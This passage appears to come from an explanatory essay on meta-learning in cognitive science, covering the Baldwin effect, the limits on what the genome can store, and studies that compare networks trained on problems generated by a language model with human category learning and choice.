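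Something that ancestors had to learn can also become innate. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated this in 1987 with organisms whose brains had 20 switches and were useful only if all 20 were set correctly. Evolution alone would be unlikely to find the right setting among about a million, because an organism with 19 correct switches did no better than one with none. They therefore let genes leave some switches open, and gave each organism 1,000 random guesses at those. An organism with ten correct switches and ten open ones had a 62% chance of finding the right setting. Organisms with more correct switches tended to find it sooner and leave more offspring, so over the generations genes came to fix most of the switches. This is called the Baldwin effect, and it amounts to moving computation from an animal's lifetime to its ancestors' lifetimes.

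Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals owe much more of their behaviour to evolution than to learning, but that their genes cannot specify every connection in a brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and can store two bits in each, or about 6 billion bits. A brain with 100 billion neurons and 1,000 connections per neuron has 100 trillion connections. Naming the target of each connection takes about 37 bits, so a complete wiring list would need roughly 600,000 times as many bits as the genome can hold. Zador concluded that genes must instead contain compact rules for wiring a brain.

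This limit rules out inheriting a detailed adult brain, but not a small learned mapping. The transformer that Jagadish and colleagues trained in 2024 has roughly 300,000 weights. At 32 bits each, they would take up less than 0.2% of the genome's capacity. About 600 networks of this size would fill the genome, leaving no room for instructions for building the rest of the body. Nobody thinks DNA stores weights like this, but the figures suggest that ancestors could pass on a few general mappings, but not a separate one for every skill.

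Evolution can only train a species on problems that keep coming up. If conditions stay the same for many generations, a fixed response takes fewer resources than learning. Learning is useful when conditions change between generations but stay steady long enough for an animal to use what it has learned. No ancestor practised chess or reasoned about witnesses to taxi accidents, so an inherited ability would have to be very general to explain quick answers to such problems.

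Someone also has to decide what a network should learn. In *The hard problem of meta-learning is what-to-learn*, Prat and Lamm (2024) consider this the harder problem. The biologist has to realise that the average length of a species is worth estimating before they can get better at estimating it. Engineers score a network separately on each task, but animals get no such scores, and how well they survive and reproduce may have little obvious connection with how well they did a particular task. According to Prat and Lamm, evolution solves this problem by favouring animals that learn the useful things. They recommend that researchers imitate animal experiments, where nobody explains the task and a sparrow, for example, has to discover for itself that the colour of sand predicts food.

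Binz and colleagues sympathise, but reply that nobody wants to simulate all of evolution to build a model of human thought. They suggest collecting practice problems from people or the environment instead. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it doesn't explain how people came to have their expectations.

### Practice on realistic problems

In most earlier work, researchers made up the practice problems. For their 2024 study, Jagadish and colleagues asked Claude 2, a language model from 2023, to propose features and categories, such as the nutrients in healthy and unhealthy food, and then to fill in examples. Collections of real data sets are too small to train on, but they can be used to check the generated problems. A simple statistical method reached about 75% accuracy on both the generated problems and 28 real ones, compared with nearly 100% on problems researchers had made up.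 In both the generated and the real problems, a few features often mattered much more than the rest.

Jagadish and colleagues then compared the trained network with people on a task that Roger Shepard and colleagues introduced in 1961. Players learn to sort eight shapes that differ in size, colour and form into categories. In the easiest of the six versions, one feature decides the category, while in the hardest, players more or less have to memorise every shape. These two versions were also the easiest and hardest for the network, with the other four in between, as they are for people. A network trained on invented problems with simple linear rules matched people much less well, with an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 0.03 for the first network.

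Jagadish and colleagues also estimated how often each of several models gave the best explanation of a person's choices.

| Experiment | Trained on realistic problems | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Eight shapes | 43% | 41% (an older Bayesian model) |
| Fourteen items with six features | 32% | 24% (comparison with remembered examples) |

The standard errors are five or six percentage points, so the first result shows no clear difference and the second shows a modest lead. The comparison with a network trained on invented problems that included complicated rules is more informative. That network gave the best explanation for only about 5% of people in the first experiment, so training on realistic problems seems to matter.

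The network also learned faster than people. In one experiment it generalised to new items in its usual way after two rounds of practice, while people needed 16 or more. Jagadish and colleagues suspect that giving the network human-like limits on memory or attention would close part of the gap.

Their 2025 follow-up covers 15 experiments and adds two kinds of task, one of which is predicting one number from another, such as weight from calories. About 75% of Claude's problems of this kind were linear, mostly with upward slopes, and people also find rising straight lines easiest to learn. In one experiment, 177 people drew the curve they thought lay behind a scatter of points. The network's average squared error in matching their drawings was 0.017 within the range of the points and 0.022 beyond it. The only other network in this comparison, which was trained on a hand-made mixture of curves,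 had errors of 0.026 and 0.042.

The other new task uses choices between two options, which Binz, Gershman and colleagues had collected for their work on heuristics. The network best explained the choices of an estimated 73% of people when the options had two attributes and 63% when they had four. When the attributes' order of importance was known, the network leaned towards the most important one but still used the others. It scored 0.34 on Jagadish and colleagues' measure of how unevenly it weights the four attributes, where equal weights score 0 and complete reliance on one scores 0.75. Their claim that it relies on a single attribute in this case is therefore an overstatement.

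A language model learns from what people write, so the problems it generates may reflect human simplifications as well as the world itself. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may already contain human limitations, in which case a network could resemble people partly because it trained on their habits of thought. They also found that the 2024 problems had a Western, and especially American, slant. Problems taken from recordings of daily life would avoid these human simplifications, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as a problem.

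### A tool for building models or a theory of people

Binz and colleagues think it unlikely that people acquire their abilities the way neural networks are trained. They expect human meta-learning to involve more elaborate processes than gradient descent, which trains most networks by repeatedly making small adjustments to their weights. In their reply to the commentaries, they repeat that they use meta-learning only as a modelling tool and make no claim about how people acquire their ways of learning.

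A good fit to behaviour supports this use much more than it supports a theory of how people learned to learn. Aitchison's theorem identifies the best predictor for a family of problems, however a learner arrives at it. Suppose one person inherited the right expectations about categories, another learned them in childhood, and a third knows them explicitly and applies Bayes' rule each time. If all three are close to the ideal, they will make nearly the same choices, and a network trained on the same family of problems will fit all of them. The fit is evidence that people's expectations suit such problems, but it does little to show whether people use a mapping trained in advance, as the first two do, or work out each answer afresh, as the third does.

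To tell where a mapping came from, researchers need to study how it changes. Binz and colleagues say this would mean following behaviour over much longer periods, such as childhood or evolution. Luca Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz tried a comparison of this kind in 2023. Children come to understand physical events, such as whether a stack of blocks will fall, in stages that psychologists have described in detail. The researchers trained networks to predict such events and looked for the same stages, first as training progressed and then as they gave the networks more capacity. The networks learned to predict many of the events, but they did not follow the same developmental path as children in either case.
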